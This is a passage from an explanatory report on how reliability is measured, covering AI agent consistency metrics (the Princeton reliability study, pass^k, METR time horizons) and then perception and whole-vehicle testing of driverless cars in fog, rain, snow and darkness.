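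Companies have begun to publish scores of this kind. OpenAI says that its GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The model's single-attempt success rate would be about 91% if all the questions were equally hard for it, but 62.5% if it always succeeded on some questions and always failed on the rest. A buyer also needs the single-attempt rate to know which case is closer to the truth.

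### Twelve metrics for agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the most detailed attempt to measure agent consistency separately from accuracy. It takes four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and defines twelve metrics for them. After rescaling, all the metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

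| Dimension | Metric | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Agreement between repeated runs on success or failure |
| Consistency | Action mix | Similarity between runs in the types of action |
| Consistency | Action order | Edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | Variation between runs in cost, time and similar quantities |
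| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with injected faults ÷ normal rate |
| Robustness | Environment | Success rate with changed data formats and tool interfaces ÷ normal rate |
| Robustness | Wording | Success rate with paraphrased instructions ÷ normal rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | Gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
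| Predictability | Brier score | Mean squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | Average seriousness of the violations that occur |

The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

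They use "reliability" for the whole collection, which is much broader than the classical definition of performing without failure for a stated time. They don't apply that definition to agents because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it isn't obvious what counts as a failure. Users may also ask an agent for almost anything, so there is no fixed mix of demands from which to calculate a failure rate. They present their metrics as a working set that should eventually lead to something more formal.

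The formula for outcome consistency is

C = (1 ÷ T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. A task on which the agent always succeeds scores 1, and so does one on which it always fails. An agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five scores only 0.04 on that task. With long-run success rates in place of pₜ, the three invented agents with the 90% average would score 0.64, 0.68 and 1.

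Running each task only a few times makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time has an expected consistency score of 0.2 rather than its long-run score of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier preprint misstated the outcome consistency calculation, so scores quoted from that version need checking.

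### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The portion of GAIA they used has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In the airline tasks of τ-bench (tau-bench), an agent serves a simulated customer and passes if the database ends in the correct state. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team kept only the 26 verified ones.

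Each agent attempted every task five times. To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, write five paraphrases of each instruction, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users produce. They also injected faults, such as failed tool calls and authentication errors, with a probability of 0.2. In addition, they changed the names and formats in the tools' data. They set the temperature to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't offer that setting, so their runs may still have involved random sampling.

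Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks have a more regular structure than GAIA's open-ended research tasks. Outcome consistency was low across all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose similar types of action in each run, but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA.

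Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than non-reasoning models, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

Surprisingly, most models scored near the maximum on robustness when tools failed or data formats changed, but many lost accuracy when the same request was reworded. The newest models did only modestly better. Some paraphrases may have accidentally changed a task's meaning, which would lower scores for reasons unrelated to robustness. That wouldn't easily explain the large differences between models, because the researchers generated the paraphrases once per benchmark and reused them across models.

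The high scores under injected faults deserve caution. If each tool call fails independently with a probability of 0.2, an agent that makes up to three calls will get an answer more than 99% of the time. Retrying is useful, but success at it is little evidence of how the agent would handle a tool that stayed down for an hour. Rabanser and colleagues say that their changes to the environment cover only some of those that agents meet in practice.

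Recent models improved more clearly on other measures. They broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and their stated confidence matched their success rates more closely.

The authors list several limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of metrics and weights is partly subjective. Running at temperature zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. A further weakness is that the τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks, so one task can move an average by almost four percentage points.

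A review published later in the year, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), builds on the same four dimensions and adds recoverability and governability for agents that keep a memory or act on outside systems. It also warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the judge and the software running the test. An agent may rank first because the chosen tasks happen to suit it. Repeating each task more often doesn't correct for this, so testing whether the lead would last requires new tasks.

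### Whether better models make the problem disappear

Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its operator can exclude, while the other fails on a different set each time. Some people argue that reliability still needs no separate measurement, because a sufficiently capable model will succeed every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model with perfect accuracy is consistent by definition, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

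The arithmetic supports them at moderate accuracy and the objectors at very high accuracy. With an average success rate of 90%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%. At 99%, it can't fall below 92%. Repeating a routine task that an agent almost always completes therefore adds much less to what the average already shows, although a 1% failure rate may still be too high if the failures are expensive.

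How much consistency an agent needs depends on its job. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can work with an assistant that succeeds nine times in ten, but that success rate may be unacceptable for an agent that changes customer records with nobody checking. For a brainstorming tool, giving the same ideas every time would be a defect.

### How the pass mark changes the verdict

The best-known measure of agents' progress uses a pass mark of only 50%. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI models, gives tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to both AI agents and human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it fits a curve for each agent that relates the probability of success to the time a human expert needs. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80%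 horizon is where it crosses 80%. In simplified form, the curve is

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, so it isn't the time for which an agent can work unattended.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). The model should therefore succeed between 50% and 80% of the time on a task that takes an expert an hour. With those two values, b is about 0.8. The same curve would put the 95% horizon near four minutes and the 99% horizon near half a minute, but these extrapolations depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

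METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because, it says, that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that nobody has the data to confirm this, and that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. His criticism is fair for anyone deciding whether to let an agent work alone, because that decision depends on the agent's current success rate on the task in question, which growth rates don't show.

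At its 50% horizon, a model can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 on those tasks was therefore about 33%, compared with under 2% if each attempt had been an independent coin toss.

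METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes longer horizons mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes". This and the Princeton finding can both be true because the two groups measure different things. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake causes it to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time, and an agent with half that error rate completes it 61% of the time. The second agent is better and has a longer horizon, but its outcome consistency on that task is slightly lower, at 0.04 instead of 0.07, because the Princeton formula gives higher scores to predictable outcomes, whether they are good or bad.

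The gap between the two pass marks is wider for a more recent model. In February 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours for the 50% mark and just over an hour for the 80% mark. In March METR (2026) corrected an error in its statistical method, lowering the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by April the 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with too few failures to locate an upper limit. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't support measurements above 16 hours.

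The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task set in January, its time-horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, although most new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-5's original 80% horizon lies in that range, so a small difference in measured success could change it substantially.

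The times people take to complete the tasks add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated speed of progress is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon.

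METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways the tasks differ from real work, including that they don't require coordinating with other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. An agent that mistakenly deletes a file and then restores it may still pass such a test, but the same mistake in a customer's database could cause the whole job to fail.

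*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their results on checkable tasks continued to improve exponentially.

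Company data also suggest a gap between benchmarks and daily work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. He found that at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the METR chart predict. The comparison is his own, and part of the gap arises because it sets extrapolations from tidy software tasks against messier research work. A company choosing an agent would face the same difference, and can measure it by running the agent several times on a sample of its own tasks.

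## Testing perception with rain, fog, snow and darkness

Rain, fog, snow and darkness affect a vehicle before its software makes any decision, because they alter what the sensors receive. The perception system is the software that turns sensor signals into a list of cars, people and signs. Engineers can test it without moving a vehicle, by feeding it recorded or altered images and comparing its output with labels that people have drawn.

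### How weather degrades each sensor

A camera depends on contrast. Fog droplets scatter light from an object out of the camera's line of sight and scatter daylight into it, so distant objects fade into grey. The contrast C falls exponentially with the distance d:

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−βd),

where C₀ is the contrast close up and β, the attenuation coefficient, describes how strongly each metre of fog weakens the light. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast has fallen to 5%, which works out at about 3 ÷ β. With β at 0.06 per metre, visibility is about 50 m.

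Rain leaves drops on the lens. Each drop blurs or shifts part of the image and may stay there for many frames. In darkness the camera collects less light, so its images are noisier. A longer exposure reduces the noise but blurs anything that moves.

Lidar supplies its own light and works as well at night as by day. Fog is harder on it than on a camera, because the pulse has to cross the fog twice. Compared with clear air, the returning pulse keeps a fraction

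e^(−2βd)

of its strength. For an object 50 m away in the same fog, the exponent is −6 and the fraction about 0.25%. At 32 m, the distance the taxi needs to stop from 50 km/h on wet asphalt, it is about 2%. Whether the lidar still registers the echo depends on its sensitivity and on the object, and a dark coat disappears sooner than a reflective sign. The calculation assumes that fog weakens the lidar's infrared light about as much as visible light.

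Droplets and snowflakes also reflect part of the pulse straight back. This backscatter comes from close to the sensor, so it can be stronger than the echo from a car further away, and the software may mistake it for an obstacle.

Car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, several hundred times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. The long wavelength also makes the picture coarse. A radar with an antenna 10 cm wide cannot distinguish objects less than about 2° apart, which is about 2 m at a distance of 50 m, so a pedestrian next to a parked van may merge with it. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that sensors can contradict one another in fog, for example when the radar detects something ahead and the camera shows only grey.

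### A corruption test step by step

A corruption test degrades existing clear images by a known amount. This avoids waiting for real fog, which varies from one morning to the next. The original labels stay valid because the objects haven't moved.

The tester begins by choosing a corruption and a way to produce it. For fog, a physical recipe mixes each pixel with the grey of the fog,

new pixel = old pixel × e^(−βd) + fog colour × (1 − e^(−βd)),

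where d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows. Cheaper recipes lay a cloudy pattern over the whole image and ignore distance.

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses three severity levels. For darkness, it multiplies the brightness of every pixel by 0.85, 0.325 or 0.3. The two harsher levels are almost identical, so an average over all three mostly measures performance under a severe loss of light and gives little information about dusk. Severity levels also usually have no physical unit, which makes them hard to relate to an operational design domain. A tester who uses the physical recipe can set the range from the domain instead. If the domain allows driving with at least 100 m of visibility, β should go up to 0.03 per metre.

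The tester then runs the unchanged model on the clear and the degraded version of each image and computes the loss. The usual formula goes back to ImageNet-C, a set of degraded photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 corruptions, including snow, frost, fog and motion blur, at five severity levels. For a corruption c, the corruption error of a model is

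CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) ÷ Σ A(s, c),

where E(s, c) is the model's error rate at severity s, A(s, c) is the error rate of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and both sums run over the five levels. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average over all 15, which researchers report as the mean corruption error.

Suppose a model's error rates in the five levels of fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and AlexNet's are 65, 75, 80, 85 and 95%. The sums are 250 and 400, so the model's corruption error (CE), the ratio of the two, is 62.5%. Part of that advantage comes from the newer model also being better on clear images. A second version of the formula subtracts each model's clear-image error at every level. If those errors are 25% for the model and 45% for AlexNet, the sums become 125 and 175, and the relative error is 71%.

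### Corruption benchmarks for driving

Driving benchmarks apply the same method to other tasks. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, degraded recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes with camera, lidar and radar data. They simulated darkness, excess brightness, fog, snow, rain and motion blur at three severity levels, and altered the lidar data to match by removing points, distorting shapes and adding stray echoes. They left the lidar data alone for darkness. The models, which combine vision with a language model, had to predict the path the car should take. Such models sometimes produce no usable path, and ordinary error measures simply skip those frames. Liao and colleagues therefore score each model by

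(error in degraded data ÷ error in clean data) × (1 + share of unusable answers).

If the average error grows from 1.0 to 1.2 m and one answer in ten is unusable, the score is 1.2 × 1.1, or 1.32. The penalty for unusable answers is mild. A system that gave no usable path in half of all frames would be undrivable on the road, but its score would be multiplied by only 1.5.

Developers can also invalidate a corruption test by training on the corruptions it uses. A model trained on thousands of images from one fog generator may learn patterns specific to that generator. Zhuo and colleagues guard against this by leaving some corruptions out of training. They built an add-on, RESBev, that predicts the current scene from the previous moment and uses the prediction to repair a degraded view. They trained it on corruptions including fog, excess brightness and lost frames. The test also included snow,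 darkness, image noise and dead cameras, which were not used in training. The scores below are for 3D object detection on nuScenes, averaged over the severity levels, where higher is better.

| Model | Clean | Fog | Snow (held back) | Darkness (held back) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, cameras only | 51.8 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 26.7 |
| BEVFormer with RESBev | 53.3 | 51.4 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| BEVFusion, cameras and lidar | 70.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 52.8 |
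| BEVFusion with RESBev | 71.7 | 72.0 | 71.9 | 70.3 |

The add-on did about as well on the corruptions held back from training as on fog, which is good evidence that it hadn't just memorised fog. The result is weaker evidence about real weather. The synthetic snow adds random flakes and reduces contrast, as the training fog also does, so the held-back snow wasn't entirely new. BEVFusion with the add-on also scored slightly higher in the synthetic fog than on clean images, which shouldn't be expected on a real foggy road.

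### From clear American roads to Swiss fog, rain, snow and night

Real images of bad weather are scarcer than images of clear weather. BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, has 100,000 labelled images but relatively few in fog, according to *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025). To fill such gaps, *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides 4,006 images selected from drives in Switzerland, about a thousand each in fog, rain, snow and darkness. It pairs each one with an image of the same place in clear daytime weather, found by matching GPS positions.

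The matched images first helped annotators label objects they couldn't see in bad weather. An annotator labelled what was certain in the bad-weather image, then used the clear image and the video to fill in the rest. This took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, tested how well five detectors found cars, buses, trucks and people in conditions absent from their training images. They trained the detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and measured their normal performance on another 3,563. They then ran the detectors, without further training, on ACDC images: 490 in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night.

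The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector for finding objects without raising false alarms. A detection counts if the predicted box and the true box overlap enough, meaning that their shared area is more than half of the area they cover together. From this score Mahin and colleagues compute

drop = (clear score − weather score) ÷ clear score,

with any improvement counted as zero. Their weather robustness index is the robustness ratio from the taxi example, here the average score in the four conditions divided by the clear score.

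| Detector | Clear score | Average in bad conditions | Index | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.437 | 0.73 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.501 | 0.75 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.509 | 0.75 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.450 | 0.80 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.192 | 0.69 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

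Every detector did worst at night, and DETR's score fell the most, by 62.9%. DETR's score in clear conditions was already so low that its training may be at fault. All five detectors were trained with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, but DETR normally needs longer training than the others.

As with the taxis, the weaker system can have the higher ratio. Faster R-CNN has the highest index, 0.80, but YOLO11m scored higher in bad conditions, with 0.509 against 0.450.

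The drops at night depend heavily on rare vehicles. The score gives each of the four classes equal weight, and the night images contain 2,000 cars but only 22 trucks and 57 buses. Detectors lost 73 to 91% of their clear score on trucks and 77 to 88% on buses, compared with 22 to 34% on cars and 35 to 49% on people. The loss on people is still serious, and it is much better supported than the figure for trucks because the night images contain 829 people.

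A larger problem is that more than the weather changed between the two sets of images. Mahin and colleagues say that their design isolates the effect of the environment, but the clear images come from American roads and the bad-weather images from a GoPro camera in Switzerland. Road markings, vehicle models, lens and image processing all differ. They also count about 11 labelled cars per clear test image, but only between 4 and 5 per Swiss image. Crowded scenes with many small or half-hidden cars are harder, so emptier Swiss streets could offset some of the damage from the weather. That might be why fog appeared to do almost no harm to detection, which is hard to reconcile with the physics. The rain figures are also uncertain because Sakaridis and colleagues describe only 1,000 labelled rain images, and the source of the other 661 is unexplained.

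ACDC's matched clear images could largely separate the effect of darkness from that of a new country and camera. Suppose a detector scores 0.68 on clear American images, 0.60 on clear Swiss images and 0.32 on Swiss images taken at night. The change of country and camera then accounts for 0.08 of the loss, and darkness for 0.28. The tester would need labels for the clear Swiss images, but the 2021 paper describes labels only for the images taken in adverse conditions. Traffic also differs between two drives along the same street, so the tester would have to average over many pairs of images.

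Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. Comparing results with those from clear weather would therefore isolate the effect of darkness better than the effects of the other conditions. A fog result, for example, would also include any effect of the glass, or water on it, on the image.

### When several detectors disagree

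A vehicle on the road has no labels to check its detectors against, so Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, examined whether disagreement between detectors could indicate a problem. The NIST researchers ran five detectors on one stop sign as a simulated car approached it at 48 km/h. At each distance, they recorded the average confidence and the standard deviation, which measures how much the five detectors differed. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, its stopping distance, and stay at or above that level.

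The first round used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, combined with four degrees of obstruction, such as a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign. This gave 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). A second round added 1,056 more with harsher settings. Of the weather and light settings, fog and a low sun had the greatest effect.

Disagreement between detectors works as a warning only when at least one of them detects the sign. If two report a confidence of 0.9 and three report zero, the average is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.44, which is clearly abnormal. If all five miss the sign, the standard deviation is zero, as it would be if all five reported full confidence. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat close agreement on low confidence as a failure of the whole system. On a real road, however, five detectors that detect nothing give the same output whether a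 stop sign is hidden or there is no sign at all.

Several of their most dramatic cases combine bad weather with the parked ambulance, but the ambulance seems to cause most of the drop in performance. In clear weather with the ambulance, the average passed 0.75 only when the car was within about 13.5 m of the sign. Rain at night reduced this distance to about 12.5 m, and a mix of cloud, rain, fog and darkness reduced it to between 11 and 12 m. All these runs fail, but the weather shortened the distance by only a metre or two.

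The pass mark was also too lenient for wet roads. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance throughout, although they calculated that a car at the same speed needs about 51 m to stop on wet asphalt. A system that recognised the sign at 30 m in the rain would pass the test but could not stop before the sign. To check the simulation, they made two drives with a real car, with a person standing in front of the sign. In the faster drive, all the detectors gave the same result, no detection, until the car was too close to stop. This supports the warning about low confidence, but they report no bad weather on either drive.

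### Whether synthetic weather predicts real weather

Corruption tests are useful only if models that cope with artificial fog also cope with real fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this on models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They scored models trained on Cityscapes, a set of mostly German street scenes in good daytime weather, on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions and on real ACDC images. They set the corruptions to severity 3 of 5 because earlier work had found 1 too weak and 5 too strong.

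They compared the two sets of scores by correlation, which is 1 when the scores rise in perfect proportion and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather to compare models, but the individual rows support a narrower claim. Synthetic snow predicted which models would do well in real snow, even though it doesn't look like real snow. Synthetic fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and pictures of frost predicted it better. This is probably because the standard fog corruption overlays a cloudy pattern without regard to distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects more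 than near ones. The weak result for night is also unsurprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

A high correlation also doesn't show how much performance a model will lose. If every model lost 10 points in synthetic snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but the synthetic test would understate the loss by a factor of three. A high correlation also doesn't prove that the synthetic corruptions are useful for prediction. A generally better model scores higher on clear, synthetic and real bad-weather images, so the clear scores alone might predict the ACDC scores nearly as well. Comparing each model's synthetic and real losses, or comparing models with equal clear scores, would show whether the corruptions improve the prediction.

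Yan and colleagues report a case where tests on synthetic and real bad weather gave opposite results. They trained ObsDrive, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), on real driving data from good and bad weather. It beat the model it was built from in all 20 comparisons on clean camera images and images with synthetic rain, fog, snow and darkness, mostly by a point or two. On real rain images from another test, using the camera alone, it did worse than the original model, answering 54.3% of questions correctly against 55.9%. The two tests also used different questions, so this doesn't prove that the synthetic test was wrong. But a developer who had run only the synthetic test would have expected an improvement in rain.

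Synthetic tests are still better for some purposes. They can show whether a software update has made a model worse in haze, because the same images are used before and after the update. They can also show the fog density at which a model begins to fail. But estimating how often the taxi will miss pedestrians in rain requires images of pedestrians in real rain.

### Whether combining sensors closes the gap

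Cameras, lidar and radar have different weaknesses, so most developers of driverless taxis combine them. Tesla relies on cameras, and US regulators have investigated crashes of its cars in glare and fog. Judging by the physics, combining sensors should help a great deal in darkness, which does not affect lidar or radar, and less in dense fog, which weakens both cameras and lidar.

The test by Zhuo and colleagues is consistent with the first part. In synthetic darkness, camera-only BEVFormer lost 48% of its score and BEVFusion, which adds lidar, lost 25%. That is still a large loss, given that lidar doesn't need daylight. BEVFusion had evidently learned to rely on its cameras, so bad images lowered its score even though the lidar data were fine. In fog, BEVFormer lost 33% and BEVFusion 25%, but this comparison probably overstates the benefit of lidar. Zhuo and colleagues describe changes only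 to the camera images, so the lidar data seem to have been unaffected by the synthetic fog.

ObsDriveBench avoids this weakness by using recordings made in real weather. Yan and colleagues took them from K-Radar, a dataset with camera, lidar and radar data in rain, sleet, snow and fog, and wrote more than 13,000 multiple-choice test questions about what each sensor can see, where objects are and what the car should do. Giving three vision-language models lidar and radar data as well as the camera image raised their average scores by only 0.1 to 4.5 percentage points. In separate tests with real images, adding lidar raised two models' scores in rain from 55.9 to 62.9% and from 54.3 to 64.1%, and their scores at night by about nine points each. A third model, trained on camera images alone, did not improve in either condition.

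One difficulty is judging which sensor to rely on. Yan and colleagues asked existing models which sensor gave the most reliable view of an object, and the models answered correctly between 8 and 44% of the time. Most of them did much better at choosing a cautious action. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, picked the right cautious action in 92% of cases but identified the dangerous object or area in only 53%. A car that slows down without locating the hazard is safer than one that doesn't slow down, but it can't steer around the hazard.

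The figures by weather don't clearly show the gap that Yan and colleagues describe between normal and bad weather in how well models judge what each sensor can see. GPT-5 scored 40% in normal weather and 54% in sleet, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in fog. Two other models have identical figures for all five weather types, which looks like a copying error. Gemini also helped write the questions and answers, so its relatively high scores need some caution, although people with training in the field checked the test.

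Testers can check whether combining sensors helps by running the full system and then each sensor alone on the same bad-weather and night recordings. If the lidar alone does better at night than the camera and lidar together, adding the camera has made the vehicle less robust, and the developers need to change how the software weighs the two.

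## Testing whole vehicles in bad weather

A vehicle may be unable to stop for a pedestrian in the rain even if its software detects every pedestrian in recordings of rain. Brakes, tyres, sensor heaters, route planning and remote staff all affect how a vehicle performs in a storm, but running a detector on recorded images tests none of them. Companies therefore test whole vehicles in weather chambers, on closed tracks, on public roads and in simulation. None of these settings combines full control of the weather with real traffic, so companies usually need several.

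### Fog and rain chambers

A weather chamber is a hall or tunnel with ceiling nozzles that produce fog or rain. The tester sets the visibility or the rain rate, puts a dummy pedestrian at a measured distance from the vehicle, and records whether the sensors detect the dummy. The French public research centre Cerema has such a chamber, about 30 m long, in Clermont-Ferrand. Because testers can reproduce nearly the same fog on another day, a chamber works well for comparing two lidars, two software versions, or a lens with and without a heater.

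The chamber's length limits what can be tested in it. The taxi in the earlier examples needs 32 m to stop from 50 km/h on wet asphalt, which is longer than the chamber. Testers can partly compensate by thickening the fog. The loss of light depends on the attenuation coefficient β multiplied by the distance, so 30 m of fog with β at 0.06 per metre weakens a lidar pulse as much as 60 m with β at 0.03. But a pedestrian 60 m away covers only a quarter as many camera pixels as one 30 m away, and a lidar echo weakens with distance even in clear air. Software that detects the dummy in the chamber may therefore miss a person farther away on the road.

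Artificial rain can also fall more slowly than natural rain. A drop 2 mm across normally reaches the ground at about 6.5 m/s, but one that starts from rest one metre above a roof sensor passes the sensor at only about 4 m/s. At the same rainfall rate in millimetres per hour, slower drops are closer together, so the air in front of the sensor holds about 1.6 times as much water as it would in natural rain. Testers can measure the size and speed of the drops and report how they differ from those of natural rain.

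Testing a parked vehicle is also unrealistic because hardly any rain lands on a vertical lens in still air, whereas a car moving at 50 km/h runs into the drops. A fan can imitate the airflow, but not the dirty spray from a lorry's wheels. Chambers are better suited to testing snow and ice that build up over time, because engineers can watch for hours whether the heaters keep up. *Creating an all-weather Driver*, the American robotaxi company Waymo's October 2025 account of its winter programme, shows a vehicle in a snow chamber.

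### Ice and lost traction on closed tracks

On a closed track, a vehicle can slide without endangering anyone. Carmakers have long used frozen lakes in northern Sweden and Finland for these tests, and some proving grounds have wetted tiles that stay slippery all year. The tester measures the surface's friction coefficient, drives the vehicle onto it at a set speed, and records the stopping distance and how far the vehicle strays from its lane. In a harder test, the left wheels are on ice and the right wheels are on asphalt, so uneven braking forces turn the vehicle and the software has to steer against the turn.

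These tests can be too easy if the software has already identified the road as icy. A vehicle can measure friction directly only when its tyres are close to slipping, which may be too late. Suppose the taxi mistakes an icy road for wet asphalt, drives at 50 km/h and detects an obstacle 60 m ahead. Its software calculates that it can stop within 32 m, but on ice it is still travelling at about 34 km/h when it hits the obstacle. To catch this failure, the tester has to place the ice where the software predicts better grip.

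Waymo says that its vehicles can distinguish between snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, that they slow down when they detect lower traction, and that they share what they find with the rest of the local fleet. The first vehicle to reach an icy bridge still has to rely on its own sensors. Frances Zhu, who researches autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, describes black ice as "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors" in Westword's *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?*.

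Test tracks lack the people who complicate driving in bad weather, such as pedestrians who step into the road to avoid a puddle or cyclists who swerve around slush. Engineers can stage these scenes with dummies, but only the ones somebody has thought of.

### Driving on public roads

Testing on public roads exposes vehicles to real weather and traffic. In a supervised test, a trained employee sits behind the wheel and takes over when necessary. Companies often count these interventions, but the count depends on the employee as well as the software. If the employee brakes before a patch of ice, nobody knows whether the vehicle would have braked later by itself. Engineers usually try to find out by rerunning the recorded drive in simulation.

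Waymo reports in a post about its winter programme that its vehicles had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. That is substantial experience, but equivalent to less than 0.1% of the 100 million driverless miles cited in the same post. Waymo describes the kinds of test it runs and calls its responses in winter conditions "consistent and thoroughly tested", but it doesn't give a failure rate, a pass mark or the number of tests, so outsiders can't tell from the post how well the vehicles did.

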